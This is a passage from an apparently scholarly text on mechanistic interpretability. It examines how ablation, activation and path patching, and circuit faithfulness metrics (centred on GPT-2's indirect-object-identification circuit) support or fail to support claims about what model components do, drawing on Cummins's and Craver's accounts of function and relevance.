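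Zeroing the 12 neurons together lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The effects of zeroing single neurons added up almost exactly to the effects of zeroing groups. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%. These results alone don't show that the neurons hold the model's knowledge of capitals.

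Yavuz then replaced the values of the same 12 neurons with their values from other capital questions. The margin changed by about 1% at most, whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one. Using the neurons' average values over other questions also made no difference.

This is because these neurons hardly vary. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average by only 0.12 on a given question. Zero is therefore about 21 times as far from a neuron's average as its activation typically is. Zeroing put the neurons in a state that none of the questions produced, while swapping values between questions barely changed their activations.

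This rules out any claim that the group carries what distinguishes one of these questions from another. If the neurons retrieved the fact that Paris is the capital of France, or marked "A" as the right letter, then values from a question with a different answer should have disturbed the output. The result applies to the questions tested and to the last token, and the same neurons could still carry such information at earlier positions. (The test is capable of giving the other answer. In the same paper's experiments on two-step riddles, other groups of neurons did react to values from other questions.)

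The remaining claim is that the neurons supply a nearly constant signal on which the size of the margin depends. A constant that favoured "A" would raise the margin when "A" is right and lower it when "B" is right, yet the strongest neuron supported the right letter in both arrangements of the options. So the signal must work together with another signal that carries the answer. It might, for example, amplify that other signal or keep the normalisation divisor small. Either would be a component capacity in Cummins's sense, and an analysis could cite it to explain why the margin is so large, but not why the model picks Paris on one question and Stockholm on another.

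The signal might also indicate that the text is a question about capitals, or that the answer should be a letter. All the questions share these properties, so swapping values among them leaves that information in place. Sharkey and colleagues point out the same limit in patching between prompts about the capitals of Italy and France. Such patching can reveal what matters for the difference between "Rome" and "Paris", but not what stays the same, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Testing for this shared information requires replacement values from a different kind of text, which is why Wang and colleagues took their averages from outside the IOI sentences.

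### Mattering and doing

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a recollection recorded in 2006, the psychologist Richard Gregory describes an objection to ablation that he first raised at an early conference on what became artificial intelligence. A radio may start to howl when you remove a part, but that doesn't show that the part was a howl suppressor. The radio is now a "modified total system", in which each of the other parts works differently because its surroundings have changed. Gregory thought neurologists made this mistake when they saw a symptom after damage to a brain region and concluded that the region had been preventing the symptom.

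Cummins's definition requires that the component can $\phi$ *in $s$*, the intact system, but the howl is a capacity of a different system, the radio without the part. Inferring what the part does in the intact radio from the howl therefore requires a further premise, that the remaining parts go on doing what they did before, apart from lacking the missing part's contribution. This may be true of an assembly line where one worker is absent and everyone else keeps to their own task. It is a poor assumption for an amplifier with feedback, and in a transformer the normalisation alone makes it false.

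The argument applies to inferring a component's function from the change in output, not to other kinds of evidence. For example, Wang and colleagues overwrote the direct contribution of the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, to the output with values from three-name sentences, and the logit difference rose. Calling the heads suppressors on that evidence alone would have been close to the mistake Gregory described. But the label also rests on an examination of the heads' matrices. Wang and colleagues repeated the copy-score test with the sign reversed, to see whether the heads write the opposite of the names they attend to, and got 98%, against 12% for an average head.

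Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a system whose workings are fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor processor design behind the Apple I and the Atari games console, and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and judged that a behaviour was lost if the processor failed to draw the game's first frame.

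Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were needed for two of the games, 186 for exactly one, and 1,565 for none. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) By the usual logic of lesion studies, some of the 186 would be "Donkey Kong transistors", a conclusion Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple operations such as parts of an adder, and there is no reason to expect that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* among three games would be needed only for that game among thirty.

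A "Donkey Kong transistor" may well have a function relative to the capacity to start *Donkey Kong*, because a full account of how the processor starts the game could cite what the transistor does, which is help to add two binary digits. The lesion establishes a connection with the target capacity $\psi$, but the label is misleading because it uses $\psi$ to fill in the blank for $\phi$. The labels "Lion King neurons" and "capital neurons" can mislead in the same way. A label of the form "needed for X" is fine as long as nobody reads it as "does X".

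The choice of replacement may have affected the results of this experiment too. A transistor stuck in the "on" position still affects the circuit, and forcing transistors off instead might have produced a different list. Jonas and Kording see more promise in narrowing the behaviour. They think they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the processor carry out the same arithmetical operation at every step, and that knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped. Researchers studying a language model can narrow the behaviour by writing the input themselves, and for a task like IOI they can start with a guess about the steps involved.

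Hu and colleagues describe this as a gap between causal relevance and causal role. Different accounts of the operation a component performs may predict the same change in behaviour. In their example, a zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of its brain, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. On the account that Hu and colleagues cite, the sudden silencing disrupts the circuits downstream, so the immediate breakdown doesn't isolate what the region itself contributes.

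Ablating a component of a language model resembles suddenly silencing a brain region more than permanently lesioning it. The ablation happens within a single run and leaves the weights unchanged, so the later layers can't learn to work without the component. To imitate a permanent lesion, researchers could remove the component, train the model further, and see whether the behaviour returns. Recovery wouldn't show that the component had done nothing in the original model, since Cummins's definition doesn't require a component to be necessary. But it would be evidence against the idea that only this component could perform the function.

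### Ablation as a first screen

These objections are aimed at people who treat an ablation as the end of an investigation, and many researchers use it as the beginning. In the procedure that Sharkey and colleagues describe for finding circuits, interventions first separate the parts of the network that are relevant to the task from those that aren't. Only then do researchers propose a function for each relevant part, design an experiment to test the proposal, and revise it, often several times. (Published papers rarely show this loop, they note, because they present only the final description.)

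I think the defence is right as far as it goes, and the microprocessor supports it.

An engineer trying to learn how the chip starts *Donkey Kong* could provisionally set aside the 1,565 transistors that made no difference and begin with the rest. Researchers can likewise ablate each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn to decide which ones to study more closely. This takes little compute, since it needs only one extra run per head and sentence.

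A screen can include components that don't belong or leave out ones that do. Later tests can correct the first error, but few researchers return to a component they have dismissed. This is a reason to start with a harsh replacement, such as zero, and then move on to gentler ones. Even with a harsh replacement, a small effect is weaker evidence than a large one, because a change in normalisation can hide a component's contribution and later components may compensate for its loss.

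Some controls make the screen more informative with little extra work. Giving random components from the same layers the same treatment shows whether *any* comparable disturbance would have had the effect. Yavuz drew one random group per question, and drawing several would also show how much the effect varies between groups. But the 12 neurons passed this control, so Yavuz recommends adding a control matched for content, which takes its replacement values from other inputs of the same kind. The report should also include the clean margin, because the same loss may reverse a narrow preference and leave a wide one intact.

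Averages used as replacements should be computed from texts outside the test set. In an early pilot, Yavuz computed them from the test questions, including the one under study, and later switched to an independent set. It also helps to choose components on one set of inputs and measure their effects on another, because the largest effects in a sample are partly due to chance.

A prediction is the control that best connects an ablation with a function. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they think a component performs and to work out what an intervention should change, where, and what should stay the same. For example, head 9.9 might copy a name, or it might supply a constant signal. Zeroing the head could lower the logit difference in either case. Replacing its output with an average over sentences with many different names should lower the logit difference only if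 the head copies, because the average keeps the constant signal and loses the name. If the head copies, the intervention should also mainly reduce the logit of the name the head was attending to, and the reduction should be greater in sentences where it attended to that name more strongly.

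## Patching to find out what a component contributes

Ablating head 9.9 can show that the model's preference for "Mary" weakens without the head's information. Patching allows a more demanding test because the researcher chooses what information to put in its place. Suppose the researcher replaces the head's output with its output on the same sentence with "Alice" in place of "Mary". If the head copies the name it attends to, the logit for "Alice" should rise, even though that name doesn't appear in the sentence the model is processing. A head that only supplied a constant signal, or only lowered the score of the repeated name, would not have this effect.

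Activation patching works like resample ablation, except that the replacement activation comes from a chosen source text instead of a random one. The source differs in a known way from the target, the text the model is running on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes patching as most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way.

Patches can go in either direction. Researchers can copy a component's output from a text where the behaviour occurs into one where it doesn't, to test whether that output is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the model can produce the behaviour without that output. If two components carry the same information, restoring either one may bring the behaviour back, but corrupting only one may have no effect.

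### Direct and indirect effects

$C(x')$ denotes a component's output on the source text $x'$. The total effect of patching it into the run on $x$ is the drop in the logit difference $m$, as with an ablation. This drop combines the patch's effects along every route to the output. An S-inhibition head changes the output mainly by changing where the name movers attend, but the total effect doesn't distinguish that from writing a name into the residual stream.

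The direct effect excludes such routes by holding everything else downstream at its original value:

$$\mathrm{DE} = m(x) - m\big(x;\, C \leftarrow C(x'),\, D \leftarrow D(x)\big),$$

where $D$ stands for all the other components after $C$. Because the final residual stream is a sum, simple arithmetic gives the answer if the normalisation divisor also stays fixed. Let $u$ be the direction in the final stream that raises "Mary" over "John", and $\sigma(x)$ the divisor in the original run. Then

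$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{\big(C(x) - C(x')\big) \cdot u}{\sigma(x)}.$$

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of calculation to measure how much each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model adds to the logit of the most likely token. The indirect effect is the patch's effect through every route except the direct one. As long as the divisor stays fixed, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. An S-inhibition head might have a direct effect near 0 and a total effect of 1, all of it through the name movers.

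Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, extends this idea to the effect of one component on another. It needs a sender, which is a single head, and a receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the input to some later heads. The researcher then does four runs:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and store every head's output.
2. Do the same on the source sentence.
3. Run the original sentence again, with the sender's output taken from the source sentence and every other head's output fixed at its original value. Record what arrives at the receiver.
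4. Run the original sentence a last time, give the receiver what step 3 recorded, and let everything after it respond.

The drop in logit difference measures how important that path is. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers patch each head's path to the logits, select the heads with the largest effects, look for earlier heads that affect those, and continue backwards through the model.

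In step 3, Wang and colleagues fix the other attention heads but let the MLPs recompute. Their "direct" effect is therefore broader than the formula above, because it includes anything that later MLPs do with the head's output. If a head wrote some code that an MLP then turned into a name, path patching would attribute the whole effect to the head.

### The source sentence decides what is tested

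The S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name. They could do this by carrying information about which name is repeated, where it first occurred, or both. A single patch can't distinguish these possibilities, so Wang and colleagues built several kinds of source sentence.

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", swapping the names in the first clause changes where "John" first occurs but not which name is repeated. Replacing both names consistently with random ones changes which name is repeated but not where it first occurs. Making Mary the giver changes both. Wang and colleagues combined these changes to produce six sets of sentences, patched in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from each set, and measured the average logit difference.

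| Repeated name in the source | Same position as in the original | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| The same name | 3.55 (no change) | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A sum of two terms fits these results with an average error of 7% of the baseline. The position contributes ±2.31, and the name contributes ±0.99, or 0 if it is unrelated. The position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name, but a researcher who had tried only the sentences with Mary as the giver would have seen the preference reverse to −3.16 and might have concluded that the heads carry the repeated name.

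Wang and colleagues also patched from sentences with longer text before the first clause, which shifts both occurrences of "John" but keeps the distance between them. The logit difference barely changed, at 3.57 compared with 3.56 before. The heads therefore seem to signal how far back the first "John" is, not its absolute position in the text.

The same method shows that duplicate token heads contribute mostly position information, although their name suggests that they identify the repeated token. Wang and colleagues patched these heads together with the induction heads, another class in the circuit that responds to repetition. Sources with an altered position produced at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, while sources with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of it. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the duplicate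 token heads' matrices copy position information, so this role has less support than the name movers' role.

### The name movers as a model case

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that write the answer by path-patching each head's route to the logits, using sources with three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. This result bears on Cummins's condition that an adequate analysis cites the component, because it locates where information about the names enters the output. It doesn't identify the component capacity $\phi$, because a head that raises the "Mary" logit and a head that lowers the "John" logit have the same effect on the logit difference, and a later MLP might also contribute.

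Comparing attention with output addresses both possibilities. The correlation above 0.81 holds for either name, so the more a name mover attends to "John", the further its output points towards "John". If the head worked by subtracting the repeated name, its output would point away from that name. The measurement also compares the head's own output with the name's vector, so no MLP intervenes. The comparison is evidence for the condition that the head can $\phi$ *in* $s$.

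The copy score, which was above 95% for all three name movers, is also relevant to the same condition. The calculation simulates full attention to a name, so it shows what the head would do with names it normally ignores, as a claim about a disposition requires.

Unlike either test, the S-inhibition patches intervene on the trigger while the model is running. When the patches reversed both the name and the position in the signals, the name movers attended to "John" instead, and the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Heads that copy whichever name they attend to should produce this result. It also confirms that the earlier heads control the later ones in the way the overall analysis requires.

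Selecting heads on evidence for $\phi$ alone would have included too many. Four of the backup heads, which take over when the name movers are ablated, have attention and output similar to those of the name movers, but they contribute little to the logit difference in the intact model.

### When a patch carries more than the claimed content

A patch replaces a head's entire output, which may contain much more than the information the researcher has in mind. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested how often this matters in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For each model and type of prompt, Quirke looked for attention heads whose removal damaged performance on that type more than on the others. Quirke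 then tested whether a simple classifier could read the task from the heads' outputs, whether restoring the outputs repaired the damage, and whether moving them to another prompt moved the computation too.

In Qwen, zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on clock-time prompts and by at most 0.486 on any other type of prompt. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired 6%. Quirke then took this head's output on prompts that asked for a time to be added and patched it into prompts that asked for one to be subtracted. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209.

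The rise of 1.209 is not evidence that the head carries the instruction to add, because a control produced a larger rise. In Quirke's same-computation control, the source and target ask for the same operation in a different context, and the score rose by 1.338. Answers in the wrong format also gained. The head evidently transferred something general about the source prompt.

A same-answer control addresses a different confound by using a source and target that require different computations but have the same answer, such as 5 + 4 and 3 × 3. If a patch between them moves the scores as much as the main patch does, the effect may come from information about the answer or the general context. In another Qwen head, a group of directions carried information about ordered choices, such as picking the largest number. Injecting the corresponding signal later in the model raised the source answer's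 log-probability by 0.222, and larger doses had larger effects. However, same-answer controls could move the scores by a comparable amount, and the top answer never changed in ten prompts chosen for their close decisions.

Quirke ran the full transfer test in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, and found no clean transfer in any. These failures count against the claim that a head selects the operation. They don't show that the heads lack a function, because Cummins defines a component's function by what it can do in the system as it performs the task. A head can meet that definition even if its output can't override a prompt that specifies something else. Overriding such a prompt is much harder. In Quirke's positive control, adding a direction known to represent a task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when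 the prompt explicitly specified the opposite.

### The dispute over patching a single direction

If a whole output carries too much, an obvious remedy is to patch only part of it. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched output is

$$C(x) + \big[(C(x') - C(x)) \cdot v\big]\, v,$$

which takes the amount of $v$ from the source and leaves everything else alone. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a suitable $v$ by gradient descent, adjusting it until patches change the model's answers in the intended way.

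Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, objected that such a patch can succeed by switching on a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the middle value plus the last. The output is always $x$ and comes from the last value, because the first value has no effect on the output and the middle one could have an effect but is always 0.

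Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that combines the leading and middle values equally changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the last value would give the same output, but this patch leaves the last value unchanged. Instead, because the leading value differs between the two inputs, the patch changes the middle value, which is normally idle. In Cummins's terms, the middle value has the capacity to change the output, but it would not appear in an analysis of how the network copies its input.

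Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in IOI. Wang and colleagues had assigned no role to the layer-8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Yet DAS found a direction in its neurons that seemed to carry the position of the names, since patching it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. After the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output was removed, patching reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%, and patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the average preference. The reduction was still 127.5% after a comparable removal.

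Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They pointed out that the right answer in the small network also fails the proposed test. The direction of the last hidden value is partly made up of directions that have no effect on the output, and removing that part makes the patch from 5 into 1 yield 1.8 instead of 5. They also noted that the MLP patch had changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. In their replication, DAS changed the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

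Wu and colleagues are right that reliance on an ineffective part doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. The answer counts are less decisive, because several components may contribute to the same function, and a real contribution can be too small to change the answer. The best evidence against the MLP direction is that patching the whole MLP did not help, and that Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They concede that the MLP may contain two real signals that normally cancel, but such an arrangement is very unlikely in random weights.

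*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range. Some of these departures are harmless because nothing downstream responds to them. Others activate hidden pathways, which may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model but should concern someone ascribing a function to a component.

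To measure this problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to interventions. In a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended on a planted route when that route visibly pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. Measuring how far the patched activation lay from natural ones did not help detect these cases.

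In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied on downstream neurons outside their usual range. The exception was a search barred from the most obvious directions, where about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B relied on such neurons. These figures give limited support to Wu and colleagues' view of how often the problem arises, because the detector found 80% to 94% of the planted cases with visibly abnormal neurons but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range. Liu and Chen also intervened only on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had expected fewer illusions than inside MLPs.

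### Predictions that can count against the role

A researcher could test the claim that head 9.9 copies the name it attends to by writing down predictions for several patches before running any of them. If the source prompt has "Alice" in place of "Mary", patching the head's output should raise the logit for "Alice", lower the logit for "Mary", and hardly change the logit for "John". The effect should remain when the researcher fixes later heads at their original outputs. If the logit for "John" rises and the logit for "Alice" doesn't, the claim is wrong and the head was suppressing the repeated name.

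A source prompt with "Mary" and "John" in the opposite order serves as a control because the answer is still "Mary". Patching from it should leave the logit difference nearly unchanged if the head copies names, but not if it carries positions. Changing only the store or the drink should also have little effect. If any of these patches changes the scores about as much as the "Alice" patch, the claim needs revising.

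Researchers can also state a hypothesis as a list of the paths that matter, then test it by patching all the others. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) does this for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated phrase. After a song lyric has used "so bad" once, they help the model predict "bad" after the next "so". The paper compares hypotheses about which earlier information these heads need to find and copy the word. A hypothesis scores 100% if patching the supposedly irrelevant paths leaves the model's loss unchanged on every example, and 0% if it does no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter.

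To test a direction found by DAS, the researcher needs sentences with new names and templates, and should also predict the effect of patching the whole component. In every case, the researcher should decide beforehand how large an effect the claim requires, since almost any patch will change the scores a little.

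## Judging whether the circuit accounts for the capacity

On Cummins's definition, head 9.9 has the function of copying names only if an adequate analysis of the IOI task includes its copying. Evidence about the head alone can't establish that, so researchers have to test the whole analysis by checking whether the 26 heads perform the task and whether they do so in the way Wang and colleagues describe.

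### The circuit as an organised account

The table traces how the circuit processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The head counts come from Wang and colleagues' descriptions, which cover 23 of the 26 heads.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | Claimed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | The first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
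| Duplicate token | 2 | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signal that the token is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 2 | The second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The final "to" | The second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The final "to" | "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final "to" | The names | Push the output away from the name |
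| Backup name mover | 8 | The final "to" | Varies by head | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

The connections between the classes make this more than a list of important heads. Each attention head forms a query at its own position and a key at every position it can attend to, and the match between the two sets its attention weights. It also forms a value at each position, which is the information it passes on. Wang and colleagues used path patching to show that the previous token heads affect the induction heads' keys. The duplicate token and induction heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. This is organisation in Cummins's sense because one could draw it as a flow chart.

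The flow chart has three steps: find the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The last step matches what the name movers do well. The first fits less well, because no class of heads specifically finds names. The duplicate token heads respond to repeated tokens of any kind, and Wang and colleagues saw the same attention pattern in sequences of random tokens. "Remove" is also loose, because the name movers attend less to "John" but nothing deletes it from the residual stream.

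### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when the circuit runs normally and the output of every other head is replaced with its average over three-name sentences. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference for the intact model, which is 3.56.

A circuit $C$ is faithful to the model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ measures performance on the task. For the IOI circuit, $F$ is the average difference between the logits of the right name and the wrong one. The circuit's average is within 0.46 of the model's, so it keeps 87% of the model's lead for the right name.

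A faithful circuit has enough parts to produce the behaviour, but it may omit others that the model also uses. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of heads, and either chain is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who found only one of them would have a perfectly faithful circuit and half of the explanation. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

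be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ knocked out". If $K$ is the chain that the researcher found, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly with the other chain. The difference is then large, and the circuit fails.

Minimality guards against padding. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

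$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large, meaning that $v$ makes a difference once $K$ is out of the way. In the example with two chains, removing a head from one chain changes nothing until the other chain is gone, so the test has to allow a choice of $K$.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check completeness on each one. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a greedy search built one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible. They also ran the tests on a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers.

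| Test | 26-head circuit | 13-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: gap to the full model | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Completeness, random subsets and whole classes | Small differences | Much larger differences |
| Completeness, greedy search | Differences of up to 3.09 | Similarly large differences |
| Minimality | Every head changes the lead by at least 1% of 3.56 | No result given |

The full circuit failed the hardest test because the circuit and the model differed by 87% of the original lead after some sets of heads were knocked out. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. The full circuit passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low, at 1% of the lead or about 0.04 of a logit, and the researchers chose a favourable $K$ for each head.

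Judged on faithfulness alone, the naive circuit is better, with half the heads and a smaller gap. This is partly because it leaves out the negative name movers, which are needed to fully explain the size of the lead. Optimising a circuit for faithfulness can therefore lead to a worse analysis.

More recent papers use the same words for different quantities. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures faithfulness as

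$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the average score on the task and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. The paper calls a circuit complete if ablating it does as much damage as ablating the whole model. This is one case of Wang and colleagues' test, the one where $K$ is the entire circuit, so it is easier to pass. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) has a similar measure called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit has the same effect as patching every component under study. The paper's reason for adding it is that faithfulness shows how much performance a circuit can support, and leaves open how much the intact model depends on that circuit.

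### How much the scores depend on the method

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed only how it was scored. The scoring choices include whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them, which values to replace them with, and whether to treat a head as part of the circuit at every position or only at some. Seven earlier studies had each combined these choices differently. Depending on the combination, the circuit scored above 100% or below 0%, compared with the original 87%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which keeps only the proposed connections at the proposed positions, had a median score well over 100%.

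Even the choice to average before or after dividing affects the score. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the average leads gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

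Some of the variation arises because different ablations test for different capacities. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection, but resampling from another input puts back identical information, so the circuit can leave it out. The choice of ablation therefore determines whether working out positions is part of the target capacity. Three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes on this model when Miller and colleagues compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit, but all three were perfect when the comparison used resampling.

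A later paper, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), explains some of the extreme scores for single sentences. It measures unfaithfulness, the distance of the normalised score from 1, on subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. For one sentence, unfaithfulness rose from 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections to around 80 as the circuit grew, although a larger circuit should do better. The extreme values came mostly from sentences where the full model's response was close to zero, so the formula divided by a tiny number. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that this variance is largely benign.

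This answers only part of Miller and colleagues' criticism, because a small denominator doesn't explain why ablating connections and ablating components give different averages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for the task of continuing a repeated sequence of words, and scored each circuit in two ways. Strict scoring preserves only the connections that the search selected. Lenient scoring preserves every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. The lenient score was up to 85 percentage points higher, and it obscured the fact that quite different sets of connections did the task equally well. However, a finer-grained test does not always give a lower score. For IOI, Miller and colleagues had found that ablating connections instead of components *raised* the score.

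Scores outside the range from 0 to 1 are also common, making up roughly an eighth of the results in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). The paper scored 59 circuits found by edge attribution patching, a popular search method, on the same kind of data used to find them. Seventeen scored below 0.3, and four did no better than the fully ablated model. Differences between circuits with such low scores are not evidence about mechanism, because the circuits don't explain the kind of data used to find them. *Query Circuits* (2025) found the normalised score too unstable for general datasets and replaced it with another measure.

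A single percentage is therefore of little use unless the researcher also reports the ablation used, the unnormalised gap, and the spread across sentences. Miller and colleagues add that researchers should test a circuit defined by connections on connections, and test a circuit defined at particular positions at those positions.

### Which parts belong to the analysis

In the philosophy of neuroscience, Craver holds that a good explanation describes "all and only" the relevant components and their organisation. Completeness and minimality are attempts to measure the "all" and the "only" respectively. Craver's test for relevance is mutual manipulability. As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* states it, something is relevant to a phenomenon if it is part of what produces the phenomenon, if intervening on it changes the phenomenon, and if intervening on the phenomenon changes it.

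Ablation is the first kind of intervention. For the second, a researcher can change the prompt so that the model no longer exercises the capacity, and record whether the component's output changes. Both tests matter, because a component can pass one and fail the other. The 12 neurons in Yavuz's experiment passed the first, since zeroing them lowered the model's margin on questions about capitals. But they failed the second for the capacity to pick the right capital, since their activations barely changed from one question to another.

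The criterion has met strong objections because it relies on James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an ideal intervention on one thing may affect another only through the first. A model's completion of an IOI sentence consists partly of what its heads do, so nobody can change the completion first and thereby change the heads. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness*, argue that within Woodward's theory the criterion implies either that no part is ever relevant in the intended sense or that being a part is a way of being a cause. They can modify the theory to avoid this, but then no experiment provides evidence of relevance. They therefore add a further criterion, which treats the impossibility of changing the phenomenon without also changing some part as indirect evidence. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and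 Causal Inbetweenness*, also sees a problem with intervening on the whole to change its parts.

*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* replies that scientists carry out such manipulations all the time, so the objection must be flawed. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, think that the critics confuse what relevance is with how we find out about it. They recast the criterion as a rule about evidence, which they call "matched interlevel experiments". Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, still consider the criticism of the original version decisive.

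The objection is weaker for language models than for neuroscience. The researcher changes the prompt, which comes before everything the heads do, so the prompt's effect on a head is ordinary causation. A practical weakness remains, because a head can pass both halves of the test for unrelated reasons. Its output may vary with the repeated name, while removing it harms performance only because it also supplies a constant signal. Patching in the head's output from a three-name sentence tests whether the part of the output that varies is also the part that matters.

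### Testing the algorithm as well as the parts

The tests so far cannot detect mislabeled heads. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality all compare sets of heads, so calling the duplicate token heads "name movers" would not change any of the three results. Cummins's definition, however, requires the analysis to explain the capacity by citing what each part does.

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard that tests this directly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops it as a general theory for interpretability. The researcher first writes the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. An alignment then assigns each variable a separate group of network components and maps the group's activations to the variable's values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always have matching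 results.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a small example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, $B_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $B_2$ for whether the second does, and answers "yes" if the two variables have the same value.

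A small network can do this with inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$ that are each 0 or 1. Two of its hidden units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, which add up to $d_1 = |x_1 - x_2|$. This sum is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. Two more units do the same for the second pair, giving $d_2$. Later units combine them into

$$y = |d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2),$$

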